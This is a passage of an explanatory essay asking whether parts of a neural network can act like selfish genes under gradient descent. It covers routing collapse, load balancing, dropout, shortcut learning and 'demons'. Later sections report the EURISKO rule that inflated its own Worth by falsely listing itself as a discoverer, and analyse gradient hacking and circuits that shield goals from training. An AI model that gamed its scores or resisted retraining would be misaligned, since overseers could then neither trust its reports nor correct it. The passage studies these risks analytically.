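Parts of a network can also last without contributing anything. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and found that around 20% of its weights had no effect on the loss at a typical step. Most of these weights were attached to pixels that are blank in every image. The slope for such a weight is zero, so gradient descent leaves it in place, like an inert transposon copy. Its share of the network can rise if other weights shrink, but it can't copy itself. Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small percentage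 at each step, so an idle weight gradually fades.

A harmful subnetwork might also last because training is stuck in a local minimum, where every small change raises the loss even though a completely different solution would work better. The first-order formula describes the direction of each step and doesn't guarantee a good end result. Such a subnetwork is malfunctioning in a way that training can't repair. It would be defecting only if the harm had helped it to grow.

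Subnetworks do not replicate independently under gradient descent. Engineers normally fix the number of weights before training, and gradient descent changes their values without copying a subnetwork from one place to another. Two parts of a network may come to compute the same thing, but each learns it through its own gradients. Some designs use one set of weights in many places, but all the uses then change together, so none can outgrow the others.

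Like meiotic drivers and the circles, subnetworks can change their share without being copied separately. But to first order, they can't gain a local advantage that harms the whole network, because gradient descent moves each one in whatever direction lowers the network's loss.

Gradient descent also has no generations, because nothing reproduces. A run of 5,000 steps changes the same weights 5,000 times. The whole network has a strong and fast influence on its parts, since its loss affects every weight at every step. A fly's fertility, by contrast, affects its genes only when the fly breeds.

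### What the link with natural selection establishes

Several researchers have shown that gradient descent and natural selection can take the same mathematical form, which might seem to contradict all this. The most general treatment is by Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. He starts from a population in which each individual is a complete list of parameters, such as all the weights of one network. Using Price's equation, he writes the change in the average list as

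$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}.$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of fitness with respect to each parameter. In a population, $\mathbf{M}$ describes how much individuals differ in each parameter and which parameters vary together. The term $\mathbf{b}$ covers other systematic changes, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is noise. As the individuals become more alike, the population approaches a single set of parameter values and $\mathbf{f}$ becomes an ordinary gradient. There is then no variation from which to calculate $\mathbf{M}$, so the algorithm's designer has to choose it. In plain gradient descent, $\mathbf{M}$ gives every parameter the same step size and has no terms linking different parameters.

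Suppose there is a large population of two-weight networks, in which $a$ and $b$ vary independently around 0.5 and 1.5, each with a variance of 0.001. Networks with a lower loss leave more descendants, in proportion to $e^{-L}$. After one generation, the average of each weight has fallen by about 0.001, the same change that gradient descent would make with a step size of 0.001.

In this population, networks compete with each other. Each network passes on $a$ and $b$ together, so within it they leave the same number of copies. They are two traits of one individual, like the length of a bird's beak and the length of its legs. Frank also derives a version with selection within and between groups, but each member of a group is again a complete parameter list. Treating one network as a group of competing subnetworks would need a different model.

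Frank himself describes the Price equation as notation for change that assumes nothing about its cause. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that one can use the resulting law to classify an algorithm without identifying an evolutionary process that would produce it. He constructs such a process from an asexual population. Once he adds a particular amount of random noise, gradient descent faithfully simulates lineages in that population. Adam, a widely used training method, does so only after he changes how it uses past gradients.

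In Grimmer's work, gradient descent corresponds to evolution in an asexual population with a fixed number of genes, where neither drivers nor transposons could gain anything. Members of the population inherit the whole genome more or less intact, so no gene can reach more of the offspring than another. The fixed number of genes also prevents a transposon from adding copies.

A simpler model gives a similar result. Suppose a parent has two offspring, one identical to it and one with a small random mutation that changes weight $i$ by $\delta_i$. Only one survives. The mutant's chance is one half plus a constant $c$ times the amount by which the mutation lowers the loss, which is about $-\sum_j g_j\delta_j$. If mutations are equally likely in every direction and each $\delta_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the average change in weight $i$ is

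$$\operatorname{E}\Big[\delta_i\Big(\tfrac12 - c\sum_j g_j\delta_j\Big)\Big] = -c\,\sigma^2 g_i.$$

This is gradient descent with a step size of $c\sigma^2$.

This falls short of a full equivalence because it holds only on average and for tiny mutations, and the noise is of a different kind. Training noise comes from the choice of examples, so two weights that matter for the same examples tend to move together, whereas weights in the evolutionary model mutate independently. The model's "fitness" is also only a score for comparing two candidates, not an expected number of descendants. The result is less surprising than it looks, because if mutations favour no direction and are too small for curvature to matter, only the slope can give the average step a direction.

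These objections matter to anyone who wants to apply detailed predictions from biology to training. A simpler limitation for subnetworks is that the model treats the complete list of weights as the genome, and the survivor keeps all of it. The model can be extended to many individuals that exchange genes, as long as each mutation spreads or disappears according to its effect on the organism's score, but transposons and drivers violate that assumption.

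### Where the first-order argument weakens

Gradient descent calculates the slope for each weight with the other weights held fixed, so when steps are large, changes that would each reduce the loss on their own can increase it together. If the step size in the two-weight example is 1, both weights fall by 1 and the output drops from 2 to 0, which is as far from the target as before. Either change alone would have removed the error completely. At a step size of 1.2, the loss nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.98.

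Steps in real training are large enough for curvature to matter. Lan and colleagues measured each weight's contribution to the change in loss by multiplying the weight's movement by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, calculated on the full training set. They also calculated slopes at intermediate points within each step to allow for curvature. Without that correction, the first-order formula would have overstated the total fall in the loss by 75% to more than 4,000%, depending on the network and training method.

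With the correction, only 50–58% of the weights that had any effect lowered the loss at an average step. Most weights alternated between lowering and raising the loss, and lowered it about half of the time. In one image-recognition network, the first and last layers had a net effect of raising the loss over the whole of training, consistently across ten runs.

The last layer of that network looks like a candidate for a part that works against the whole, especially since training went better when Lan and colleagues froze it at its random starting values. They suspected that the cause was a delay. Their training method used momentum, which bases each step on an average of recent gradients, and the information in that average was about nine steps old. When they shortened the delay for the last layer alone, that layer went from raising the loss to lowering it, and eventually the neighbouring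 layers began to raise it instead. Layers that are out of step with each other would produce this pattern. There is no sign that the last layer grew stronger because of the harm it did, so this counts as a malfunction. These were small networks, though, and measuring gradients on all the training data at every step would take a great deal of computation for a large language model.

Steps can also be harmful because the slopes are usually estimated from a small random batch of examples. If the batch gives a slope $\tilde g_i$, the weight contributes about $-\eta\, g_i \tilde g_i$ to the change in the full loss, which is positive when $g_i$ and $\tilde g_i$ have opposite signs. A subnetwork can therefore grow for a while by chance even though it makes the network worse. But the batch slopes are correct on average, so these errors don't systematically favour one part over another. In this respect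 they resemble chance changes in a small population more than drive.

Some training methods also link the weights, as $\mathbf{M}$ does in Frank's law, so one weight can be carried along by its link to another, like a passenger gene. Suppose the slopes are 1 for $a$ and −0.1 for $b$, and the method adds 0.9 of each weight's slope to the other's. Then $a$ moves by $-0.91\eta$ and $b$ moves by $-0.8\eta$, although its own slope would have raised it. The change in $b$ raises the loss by $0.08\eta$, while the change in $a$ lowers it by $0.91\eta$.

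Engineers sometimes deliberately block gradients. A deep Q-network, which learns to predict the rewards of actions, trains partly on the predictions of a second network, whose weights stay fixed except when the program periodically replaces them with a copy of the first network's. The first network therefore affects its own future targets, but its gradient omits this effect. The first-order argument still applies to the current targets, but it doesn't cover any influence a pattern might have on its later reinforcement.

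The clearest exception is a network whose parts have different losses. Suppose that $a$ in the two-weight example follows the usual rule, but each step moves $b$ in the direction that raises the loss. With a step size of 0.1, $a$ falls by 0.1 and $b$ rises by 0.1. The output stays at 2, so the error never shrinks, while $b$ grows without limit. This meets the definition of defection because $b$ gains on $a$ through an effect that keeps the loss high.

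Generative adversarial networks have a milder form of this arrangement. One network, the generator, produces artificial data such as images, and a second, the discriminator, is trained to tell this data from real data. Training improves each at the expense of the other. Guttenberg and colleagues discuss a common failure called mode collapse, in which the generator stops covering the full range of the data and jumps from one small part of it to another. This can lower the generator's loss against the current discriminator, but it makes the pair less useful. Mode collapse is less common when the generator trains against a version of the discriminator that has already had time to adapt. Separate losses can thus create conflict between parts, but engineers have to assign those losses.

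### Giving neurons a fitness of their own

Engineers can also add selection among the parts of a network directly. Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, gave each neuron in a small network a "population mass" $p_i$, a number that multiplies the neuron's weights. Gradient descent trained the weights as usual, and a second rule changed the masses:

$$\Delta p_i = \eta_p\, p_i(\phi_i - \bar\phi).$$

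Here $\phi_i$ is the neuron's fitness, $\bar\phi$ is the average fitness weighted by mass, and $\eta_p$ sets the speed. As with gene variants, a neuron's mass grows if its fitness is above average, and the change is proportional to the mass it already has. Shah and Khan defined fitness as the absolute value of the loss's slope with respect to $p_i$, minus a small penalty for large masses. Because they dropped the slope's sign, a neuron whose output raises the loss is as fit as one whose output lowers it by the same amount.

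Their rule can produce defection in the two-weight network. Suppose $a$ and $b$ each have a mass of 1, so that the output is still 2, and there is no penalty. The slopes of the loss with respect to the two masses are 0.5 and 1.5, so $b$ is fitter, and the average fitness is 1. With $\eta_p = 0.1$, the mass of $a$ falls to 0.95 and that of $b$ rises to 1.05. This moves the output further from the target, to 2.05, and raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.55. The rule gives $b$ more mass because $b$ has a larger effect on the loss than $a$, even though that effect is harmful.

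Shah and Khan didn't test whether harmful neurons gained mass in their experiment, and ordinary gradient descent probably corrected most of the damage, since its step size was 20 times that of the selection rule. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. No mass fell below 0.6, so none of the 768 neurons came close to dying out. Removing the 35% of neurons with the smallest masses after training lowered accuracy to about 95.5%, and removing half lowered it to about 88%. These results come from a single run. They show that selection among neurons is easy to add, but adding it required a second update rule alongside gradient descent.

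### What engineers select when they copy networks

In some training methods, engineers or their programs do make copies. In population-based training, several networks learn in parallel, and the program sometimes replaces a weak one with a copy of a strong one. Frank treats this as selection among networks, with gradient descent improving each network between rounds of copying. Population-based training meets all of Lewontin's conditions, because the networks differ, each copy inherits the original's weights, and better networks leave more copies.

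The unit of selection is again the whole network, so all its subnetworks leave the same number of copies. A faulty subnetwork can still spread if the rest of its network is good enough. If the best of 16 networks contains a fault and its copies double every round, all 16 will have the fault after four rounds, unless further training removes it. But the fault is a passenger, since the network would have spread at least as well without it.

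Engineers can also copy part of a network. Many large language models contain groups of interchangeable blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Engineers can create the experts by duplicating one trained block several times. This adds copies of a part without adding networks, so it is a form of independent replication. It isn't selection, because the engineers duplicate the block whether or not it has done better than others.

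Selection among experts would begin if engineers regularly duplicated the busiest ones and deleted the rest. An expert could then gain copies while making the network worse, if the router often sent it inputs that another expert would have handled better. That advantage would disappear if engineers kept only the duplications that lowered the network's loss.

Engineers also merge separately trained networks, often by averaging their weights. A plain average gives all parts of a network the same weighting, much as fair meiosis gives both variants of a gene the same chance of being passed on. Taking some layers from one network and some from another is closer to sexual reproduction, because a layer can then be passed on without the other layers it was trained with. If engineers keep the merged networks that perform best, a layer that enters only its share of the merged networks can spread only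 by improving their performance. A harmful layer would have to enter more than its share to spread, perhaps because the merging rule favoured layers with large weights. Engineers could check for this much as geneticists check for drive, by counting how many merged networks receive each layer and comparing the performance of networks with and without it.

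## Can training strengthen one part of a network at the cost of the whole?

Plain gradient descent with small steps doesn't strengthen a subnetwork for making the network worse, but a subnetwork can still benefit from already being strong. In a network with several layers, a signal passes through one weight after another, and the gradient for each weight depends on the size of the others. A strong pathway can therefore learn faster than a weak one. This is an example of self-reinforcement, in which a part strengthens faster because it is already strong or because the network uses it often.

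### How a head start persists

Suppose that a pathway has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and multiplies its input by $s = uv$. Several such pathways add their outputs together to match a target $\sigma$, and the loss is half the squared error. Gradient descent then changes $u$ in proportion to $v$, and $v$ in proportion to $u$. If the two weights are equal and the steps are very small, the pathway's strength changes at the rate

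$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s\Big(\sigma - \sum s\Big),$$

where the sum runs over all the pathways. Growth is now proportional to present strength, as it is for a gene variant.

Let $\sigma = 1$, and let two pathways start at 0.01 and 0.001. Both grow by the same percentage, so the stronger one stays ten times as large. They stop growing when their sum reaches 1, at about 0.91 and 0.09. The stronger pathway contributes most of the total only because it started ahead. This may partly explain why circles with a strong initial signal tended to survive in Ding and colleagues' networks.

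The ratio widens if the pathways are deeper. With three equal weights in each, the growth rate becomes $3s^{4/3}(\sigma - \sum s)$, so a stronger pathway also grows by a larger percentage. From the same starting values, the pathway strengths end at about 0.996 and 0.004.

The gap between pathways also widens if one learns faster for some other reason. If two pathways, each with two weights, start at a strength of 0.001 and one learns twice as fast, they end at about 0.97 and 0.03. If both start at 0.1, they end closer together, at 0.73 and 0.27, because they have less growing to do, so the difference in speed has less time to matter.

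### The neural race

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) describe learning as a race between pathways. They studied networks with switches that turn pathways on or off for each input. In one task, a network had to connect ten groups of inputs to ten groups of outputs. It could learn a separate pathway for each of the 100 pairings, or send them all through a shared middle layer. Every pairing that uses the shared layer helps train it, so the shared pathway learns faster and comes to dominate.

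The shared route also lets the network handle pairings that were missing from its training. In these experiments, the shared route won reliably once training covered about 40% of the pairings. The result was similar for 1,600 tasks based on small photographs and 10,000 based on handwritten digits. This result depended on small initial weights, as we would expect from the arithmetic above. Networks with large initial weights learned the pairings in their training data but failed on the others.

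A pathway can also win because of an accident of its starting values. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, analysed two pathways without assuming that $u$ and $v$ are equal. The difference $\lambda = u^2 - v^2$ stays constant during training, and in the notation used here the rate becomes

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4s^2}\,\Big(\sigma - \sum s\Big).$$

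A pathway with unequal weights can therefore start quickly even if $s$ is tiny. If two pathways both start at 0.001, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the other with $\lambda = 0$, the unequal one grows 50 times as fast at first. It ends at about 0.96, and the other ends at about 0.04. With a larger imbalance, the faster pathway can finish before the slower one has noticeably begun, in which case only the faster one learns.

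These results come from simplified networks, but in *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in a small standard network. They gave it four examples that either a single straight cut or a more complicated boundary could separate. The network's progress closely matched that of whichever solution was faster to learn. When the gap between the two classes was fairly narrow, the complicated boundary was faster, and the network learned it even though a straight cut would have worked.

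None of these winning pathways works against the network. The error $\sigma - \sum s$ trains all the pathways, and the loss measures the same error. A pathway can deprive its rivals of training signal only by reducing that error, which improves the network. *Segregation Distorter*, by contrast, removes its rivals by destroying sperm that the fly could have used.

The network may still pay a price, because the losing pathway might have become part of a better solution. If training with a different winner would have ended at a lower loss, the actual winner has cost the network something. But that is a better solution forgone rather than damage to the existing one. The winner grew because it lowered the loss, and it would have grown just as well if no better alternative had existed. (This reasoning assumes a fixed target, which reinforcement learning often doesn't provide.)

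### Routing collapse

Self-reinforcement can be stronger in mixture-of-experts models, which have a router and interchangeable experts. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives the example of Kimi K2, which has 384 experts and sends each token (a word or part of a word) to eight of them. The model uses about 3% of its roughly one trillion weights for any one token.

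In a mixture-of-experts network, each expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it. If one expert is slightly better at the start, the router sends it more tokens, the extra training improves it, and the router becomes even more likely to choose it. In the extreme case, called routing collapse, a few experts process nearly all the tokens and the others remain almost untrained.

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces this feedback to two experts with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. The router chooses the first with probability

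$$p_1 = \frac{e^{r_1/T}}{e^{r_1/T} + e^{r_2/T}},$$

where a higher temperature $T$ makes the choice more random. Each time the router chooses an expert, that expert's score rises in proportion to $a$. Both scores also decay at a rate $\gamma$. On average, the difference $y = r_1 - r_2$ follows

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a\tanh\frac{y}{2T} - \gamma y + h,$$

where $h$ is an outside bias towards the first expert.

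Without a bias, the experts settle at equal shares if $a$ is at most $2\gamma T$. Above that, equal shares are unstable and one expert comes to receive most of the tokens. If $\gamma = T = 1$ and $a = 3$, the router eventually sends about 93% of tokens to one expert, and which one depends on chance. At $a = 4$ the figure is 98%, and that expert stays in the lead until the bias towards the other exceeds about 1.07. With a smaller bias, either expert can be in the lead, depending on what happened earlier.

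In this model, an expert's score rises simply because the router chose it, so the router could come to favour a useless expert. But the model has no loss function, and Kiselev assumes the feedback rather than deriving it from gradient descent. The model shows that strong enough feedback would make the router keep favouring the same expert, but Kiselev does not show that training produces feedback that strong.

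Kiselev also trained small networks. In one test, each of two experts could fit only a straight line, while the target consisted mainly of two different lines. The router sent each input to one expert, and Kiselev added a bias towards one of the two. Nearly all the inputs then went to that expert, and the error rose because one line had to fit both halves of the target. In a similar test with images of digits, accuracy fell as the bias increased.

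Collapse was harmful in these tests, but for two particular reasons. Kiselev imposed the bias from outside, so the favoured expert didn't win through its own effect on the network. The experts were also deliberately small. If they had been larger, one could have recognised all the digits by itself, and collapse would hardly have affected accuracy.

### How a neglected expert recovers

If a neglected expert would do better than the favourite, gradient descent should raise its probability again. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, explain why this can take a long time. For two experts, let $p$ be the probability of the neglected one, and let $\Delta g$ measure how much the loss favours it. Then

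$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta g.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ appears twice, so a small $p$ slows the expert's rise in two ways. Changing the expert's score hardly affects the output, so the slope of the loss with respect to the score is small. Changing the score also hardly affects $p$. With $\Delta g = 1$, an expert takes about 54 units of time to rise from 1% to 50%, and about 506 units if it starts at 0.1%. It is therefore easy to keep a neglected expert's $p$ low, even when raising it would reduce the loss.

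Recovery can be much faster with more than two experts. If the experts the router uses most are also those the loss favours least, training moves probability away from them, and some of it goes to the neglected expert. Starting that expert at a tenfold lower probability then adds a roughly fixed amount to the recovery time instead of multiplying the recovery time by about ten.

Concentration isn't always a failure, either. Xu and his co-authors prove that if the experts don't change and the loss has fallen far enough, the router settles on the experts whose combined output comes closest to the target and drops the others because they don't help. If the experts also learn, then in a simplified model with a single target, every expert keeps some probability, though it may be tiny, because the error reaches zero before any probability does.

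To test how a neglected expert recovers in a working language model, the researchers trained a small one on news articles, with eight experts in each layer and no load balancing. They reduced the router's average probability for one expert to between 0.5% and 4%, then measured how long that probability took to return to 5%. In a parallel run with the same data, they removed part of the signal that made the router treat this expert differently from its main competitor, but only for the news category in which the router had used the neglected expert most.

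The average recovery time rose from 796 to 840 training steps, counting experts that hadn't recovered by step 1,024 as taking that long. With a limit on the number of tokens each expert could accept, it rose from about 811 to 870. The delay is modest, and part of it may have come from weaker updates in general, since the experiment didn't control for their size. But it suggests that the gradient contains information that helps a neglected expert recover. The same loss that lets an early favourite grow can also slowly correct the imbalance.

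### What load balancing costs

Engineers usually don't wait for experts to recover. A common method adds a penalty to the loss,

$$\alpha N \sum_i f_i P_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is its average probability, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to one of them. If they share the work equally, the penalty is $\alpha$. If one takes 70% and the others 10% each, with probabilities to match, it is $2.08\alpha$. The slope with respect to $P_i$ is $\alpha N f_i$, so the busy expert's probability gets seven times as strong a downward push as the others'.

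Another method adds a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score when the router makes its choice. After each batch of data, the program updates the bias by

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \beta\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar n - n_i),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens the expert received, $\bar n$ is the average over all experts, and $\beta$ is a small constant. The bias falls for busy experts and rises for idle ones.

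Both methods have drawbacks. The penalty can conflict with the task, because gradient descent reduces the sum of the two terms and a step may make predictions worse to even out the traffic. The bias avoids this conflict in the gradient, but it can still send tokens to a less suitable expert. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, compared the two in language models with 10.3 billion weights. The average score on seven benchmarks was 66.3% with the penalty and 64.3% with the bias. They tested only one or two values of $\beta$ at each model size, so the bias might do better with other values.

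Equal traffic also doesn't make all experts equally good. Teng's group therefore kept the balancing penalty but gave more weight in training to cases where experts had high losses. This raised the average to 67.7%. When the group deliberately sent tokens to experts that the router ranked in the middle, the increase in loss was 4.3% smaller than with standard training.

Load balancing resembles a suppressor gene because it removes the advantage that lets one part spread. In Kiselev's model, a balancing term of strength $\rho$ reduces the feedback from $a$ to $a - \rho$, and the lock-in disappears once $a - \rho$ is at most $2\gamma T$. Like the suppressors in Scott and West's models, balancing also has a drawback.

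But a suppressor gene usually acts on a particular driver, while load balancing acts on every busy expert, including one that is busy because it performs best. The bias can also give a poor expert tokens that the router would rightly have sent elsewhere. That expert makes the network worse, but it isn't defecting, because the bias would push a good expert towards the same equal share.

### Dropout and recombination

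Another method, dropout, is meant to stop units from becoming too closely adapted to each other. It switches off a random selection of units at each training step, which makes it harder for a unit to depend on particular other units. All the units are available again after training. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes the method in detail.

Dropout's inventors cited a theory of sexual reproduction as one motivation for the method. As *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012) summarises it, the theory is that selection under sexual reproduction favours gene variants that work adequately with many different partners, rather than the best combinations of variants. Dropout gives a unit new partners at each training step, much as recombination gives a gene new partners in each generation.

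Dropout can also undo a head start. Suppose that the program switches off each of the two pathways from the earlier example half of the time, independently, and doubles the output of any that remain. The doubling keeps the average output the same, but the random switching adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum s^2$ to the expected loss. The rate of growth for pathway $i$ becomes

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = 2s_i\Big(\sigma - \sum s - s_i\Big).$$

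The stronger pathway now grows by a smaller percentage than the weaker one. If they start at 0.01 and 0.001 with $\sigma = 1$, both end at one third, so neither dominates. But with dropout turned off, their outputs add up to two thirds instead of 1, which makes the network less accurate on this simple task. Recombination has a comparable drawback, since it breaks up good combinations of genes as well as bad ones.

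Dropout is only partly analogous to recombination. Recombination can permanently separate a driver's killer gene from its resistant target. With dropout, any separation is temporary because the same units return to the same network. Dropout also doesn't affect which parts leave copies.

### Shortcut subnetworks

A network can also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They coloured the images so that colour matched the correct class 90% of the time. The networks learned colour quickly, and the shape of the digits became more important only later. Colour accounted for about 25% of the variation in the images, and the two classes of digits for about 17%.

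To explain which feature wins, the researchers assume that one subnetwork handles the shortcut and another handles the "core" feature, here the digit. They then treat training as a game whose players are the training examples, not the subnetworks. Each example pushes the weights in a direction that mainly trains one subnetwork, and its payoff is the resulting fall in its own loss. Their formulas give the payoffs below if the shortcut has a head start of 0.4 and the interference between the subnetworks is 0.5.

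| | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Example follows the core feature | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Example follows the shortcut | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Every example would benefit most if all of them followed the core feature. But the core feature benefits an example more than the shortcut does only if more than 57% of the examples already follow the core feature. In the model, examples switch to whichever option benefits them more, with occasional random switches to the other. If every update uses all the data, moving the system from the shortcut to the core feature would take random switches by 57% of the examples, while moving it back would take only 43%. The system therefore spends almost all of its time on the shortcut in the long run.

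Small random batches change this result. If a few examples switch to the core feature and happen to fall in the same batch, each gets 1.2, while examples in the other batches get 0.6. The core feature can then spread, so it predominates in the long run.

The experimental results matched this prediction, though the difference was small. Both kinds of training reached 100% accuracy on the training data. On new images with the same link between colour and class, the network trained on all the data at once scored 97.1%, and the one trained in batches of 128 scored 98.1%. Colour alone would give only 90%, so even the first network must have learned a good deal about the digits. However, the first network's internal responses still separated the images mainly by colour, while the second network's separated them mainly by class.

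There is also some evidence for separate subnetworks. The researchers took a trained network, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer to use as few units as possible. The retrained layer needed three of the 32 units to recognise the class of digits and a different unit to recognise colour. This shows that the network represented the two features in different places, but not that they competed during training. The game is also partly an assumption, because the researchers didn't derive the rule for switching strategies from gradient descent.

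A shortcut subnetwork grows because it lowers the training loss. It looks more like a defector than a fast pathway does, because it can make the network fail badly when colour no longer matches the class, but those failures appear on other data, which have no influence on the update. Even if we measured the network's performance on those data instead, the harm would not contribute to the subnetwork's growth, which would be just as fast if the network were never given an image with the wrong colour.

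## Can a learned pattern influence its own reinforcement?

A shortcut doesn't affect which images a network is trained on next, because the training set is fixed. If a learned pattern could influence its own later updates, it might strengthen itself even while making the network worse. This feedback loop is hard to set up with fixed data but easier in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task.

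### Demons and growing hills

*Demons in Imperfect Search*, by the AI researcher John Wentworth, describes the loop in a fable about a ball rolling down a bumpy slope. The ball's height stands for the loss. Gradient descent responds only to the slope directly under the ball, so it can miss a steep drop behind a small bump. Some bumps happen to deflect the ball onto a path where they grow taller. When two of them push in different directions, the ball follows one and leaves the other behind, so over time it ends up among the bumps that steer it best. Wentworth calls a pattern that sustains itself this way a demon.

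Some of his examples have nothing to do with training. Chemical reactions tend towards states of lower free energy, but often have to cross an energy barrier first. Some early chemicals happened to lower the barriers to reactions that produced more of the same chemicals, and life developed from this process. In a company that aims for profit, managers tend to choose projects that make them look good. Some of those choices change how the company measures performance, which makes it even easier for the managers to look good.

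In the comments on the post, Wentworth distinguished demons from local minima. A ball in a local minimum is stuck in whichever hole it met first. A demon requires competition, in which patterns that steer the search better displace those that steer it worse. He thought this could happen only if a bump that steers the ball now is likely to keep steering it later. Another participant pointed out that a program can return to a saved copy or start again. A demon can therefore waste a program's time, whereas a parasite can take resources from its host and use them to grow.

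*Tessellating Hills* (2020), a post by a pseudonymous programmer, tested whether ordinary gradient descent with a little random noise could produce a demon. The loss function was

$$L(\mathbf{x}) = -x_0 + \epsilon \sum_{j=1}^{16} x_j\,S_j(\mathbf{x}).$$

The ball's position has 17 coordinates, $x_0$ to $x_{16}$, all zero at the start. The term $-x_0$ gives the landscape a steady downhill slope. Each $S_j$ is a fixed pattern of hills, made by adding a few random sine waves, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. Because $x_j$ multiplies $S_j$, these hills grow taller as the ball moves along $x_j$. If they also tend to push the ball in that direction, they keep growing.

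For the first 2,500 steps, $x_0$ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Then one combination of hills began to reinforce itself and grew rapidly, slowing after about step 3,500. From step 4,000 the ball was stuck in a valley. A simpler landscape with one pattern, $-x_0 + \epsilon x_1 \sin x_0$, helps explain why it stopped. The steady term contributes $-1$ to the slope along $x_0$, and the hills add at most $\epsilon x_1$. If $\epsilon = 0.01$, the ball can keep rolling along $x_0$ as long as $x_1$ is below 100. Above that, some stretches run uphill.

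The programmer agreed with a commenter that the model was contrived, since the formula itself makes each pattern grow when the ball moves in a particular direction. Nobody knows how often the loss of a real network has this property. It is also unclear whether the patterns competed, as the ball may simply catch on the first suitable ridge. Another commenter got the same behaviour with only one pattern. The programmer replied that some random landscapes produced no demon, but in the example offered, the ridges ran at exactly the wrong angle to catch the ball, and its progress still slowed sharply in a longer run.

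Another objection was that traps should be rarer in landscapes with many dimensions, where there is usually some way down. When someone repeated the experiment with 1,000 dimensions instead of 16, the ball still seemed to be heading for a valley after 10,000 steps.

Even if the patterns did compete, they would be unlike the parts of an organism. The programmer wrote the loss function beforehand, and training doesn't change it. Training also lowered the loss all the way to a minimum, though it missed a better solution, as it did with the pathways that won the neural race.

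### A rule that took credit for others' work

EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, contained a pattern that raised its own score. The program searched for useful concepts and rules of thumb, including rules for finding more rules. It gave each one a score called Worth, which affected how much the program used it. In 1983 Lenat described a new rule that soon had almost the highest possible Worth, although he couldn't at first see what it was good for. The rule raised its Worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery.

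The rule comes close to defection as defined here. It gained by falsifying the scores that guided the program's search, and any effort the program put into it was taken from more useful rules. Lenat found this hard to prevent, because the rules could modify the program's code, including any safeguards he added. He finally protected a small part of the code so that the rules could not modify it.

Gradient descent has this protection from the start. Backpropagation calculates the slopes from outside the network, and no weight can overwrite the slope it receives. A weight can influence its own slope only through what the network computes.

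### Circuits that resist being changed

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist, suggested in her 2025 comparison that some circuits might survive because they are hard for training to rewrite. She expects this mainly where gradients don't reach a circuit, or where disturbing it would raise the loss. She likens such circuits to meiotic drivers, and a model that deliberately guards its goals to cancer, which evades the body's controls. In experiments, some language models have sometimes behaved in ways that protect their existing tendencies from training.

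Elmore presents the comparison as speculation, and it fits drivers imperfectly. A driver gains on its rivals, while a circuit that no update reaches merely stays in place, like the idle weights discussed earlier. Training preserves a circuit if disturbing it would raise the loss, because the network currently depends on it. Something harmful might persist along with that circuit, as a passenger gene does inside an inversion. Elmore notes that gradient descent has no direct counterpart to recombination, which normally separates good genes from bad ones. But gradient descent can adjust each weight separately, so it needs no such counterpart unless the same weights do both the useful and the harmful work.

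*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that a harmful subnetwork probably could not steer its own gradients. Its author tried for some time to build simple examples by hand but failed, and acknowledged that this might reflect a lack of creativity.

A small example gives an idea of the difficulty. Suppose that a harmful pattern has strength $h$ and adds $h$ to the loss, so training steadily weakens it. Suppose also that the network contains a guard, a circuit that disrupts the output whenever $h$ moves away from a stored value $h_0$. The loss is then

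$$L = h + K(h - h_0)^2,$$

where $K$ is the strength of the guard. If training couldn't change the guard, $h$ would stop falling at a distance of $1/(2K)$ below $h_0$. With $K = 5$, that is only 0.1. But the network has to store $h_0$ in its weights too, and gradient descent lowers the loss by moving $h_0$ towards $h$. The gap settles at about 0.05, and from then on both numbers fall together. The guard has halved the speed at which the pattern weakens, and a stronger guard would do no better. Training also reduces $K$, because the guard raises the loss whenever there is a gap.

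The guard would work much better if gradients couldn't reach it, which fits Elmore's suggestion about shielded circuits. Computations that change only in abrupt jumps could block gradients, since their slope is zero almost everywhere. This still wouldn't explain why training would build the guard.

Elmore also uses human minds as an example of unintended goals, because people want things, such as sex, that no longer reliably spread their genes. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Quintin Pope disputes a similar argument about ice cream, which people like although their ancestors never ate it. He argues that people learn to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, and that their taste for it is not an evolved preference misfiring on a new diet. If he is right, the example is better evidence about which behaviours a learning process rewards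 than about hidden goals.

### How a costly habit can spread

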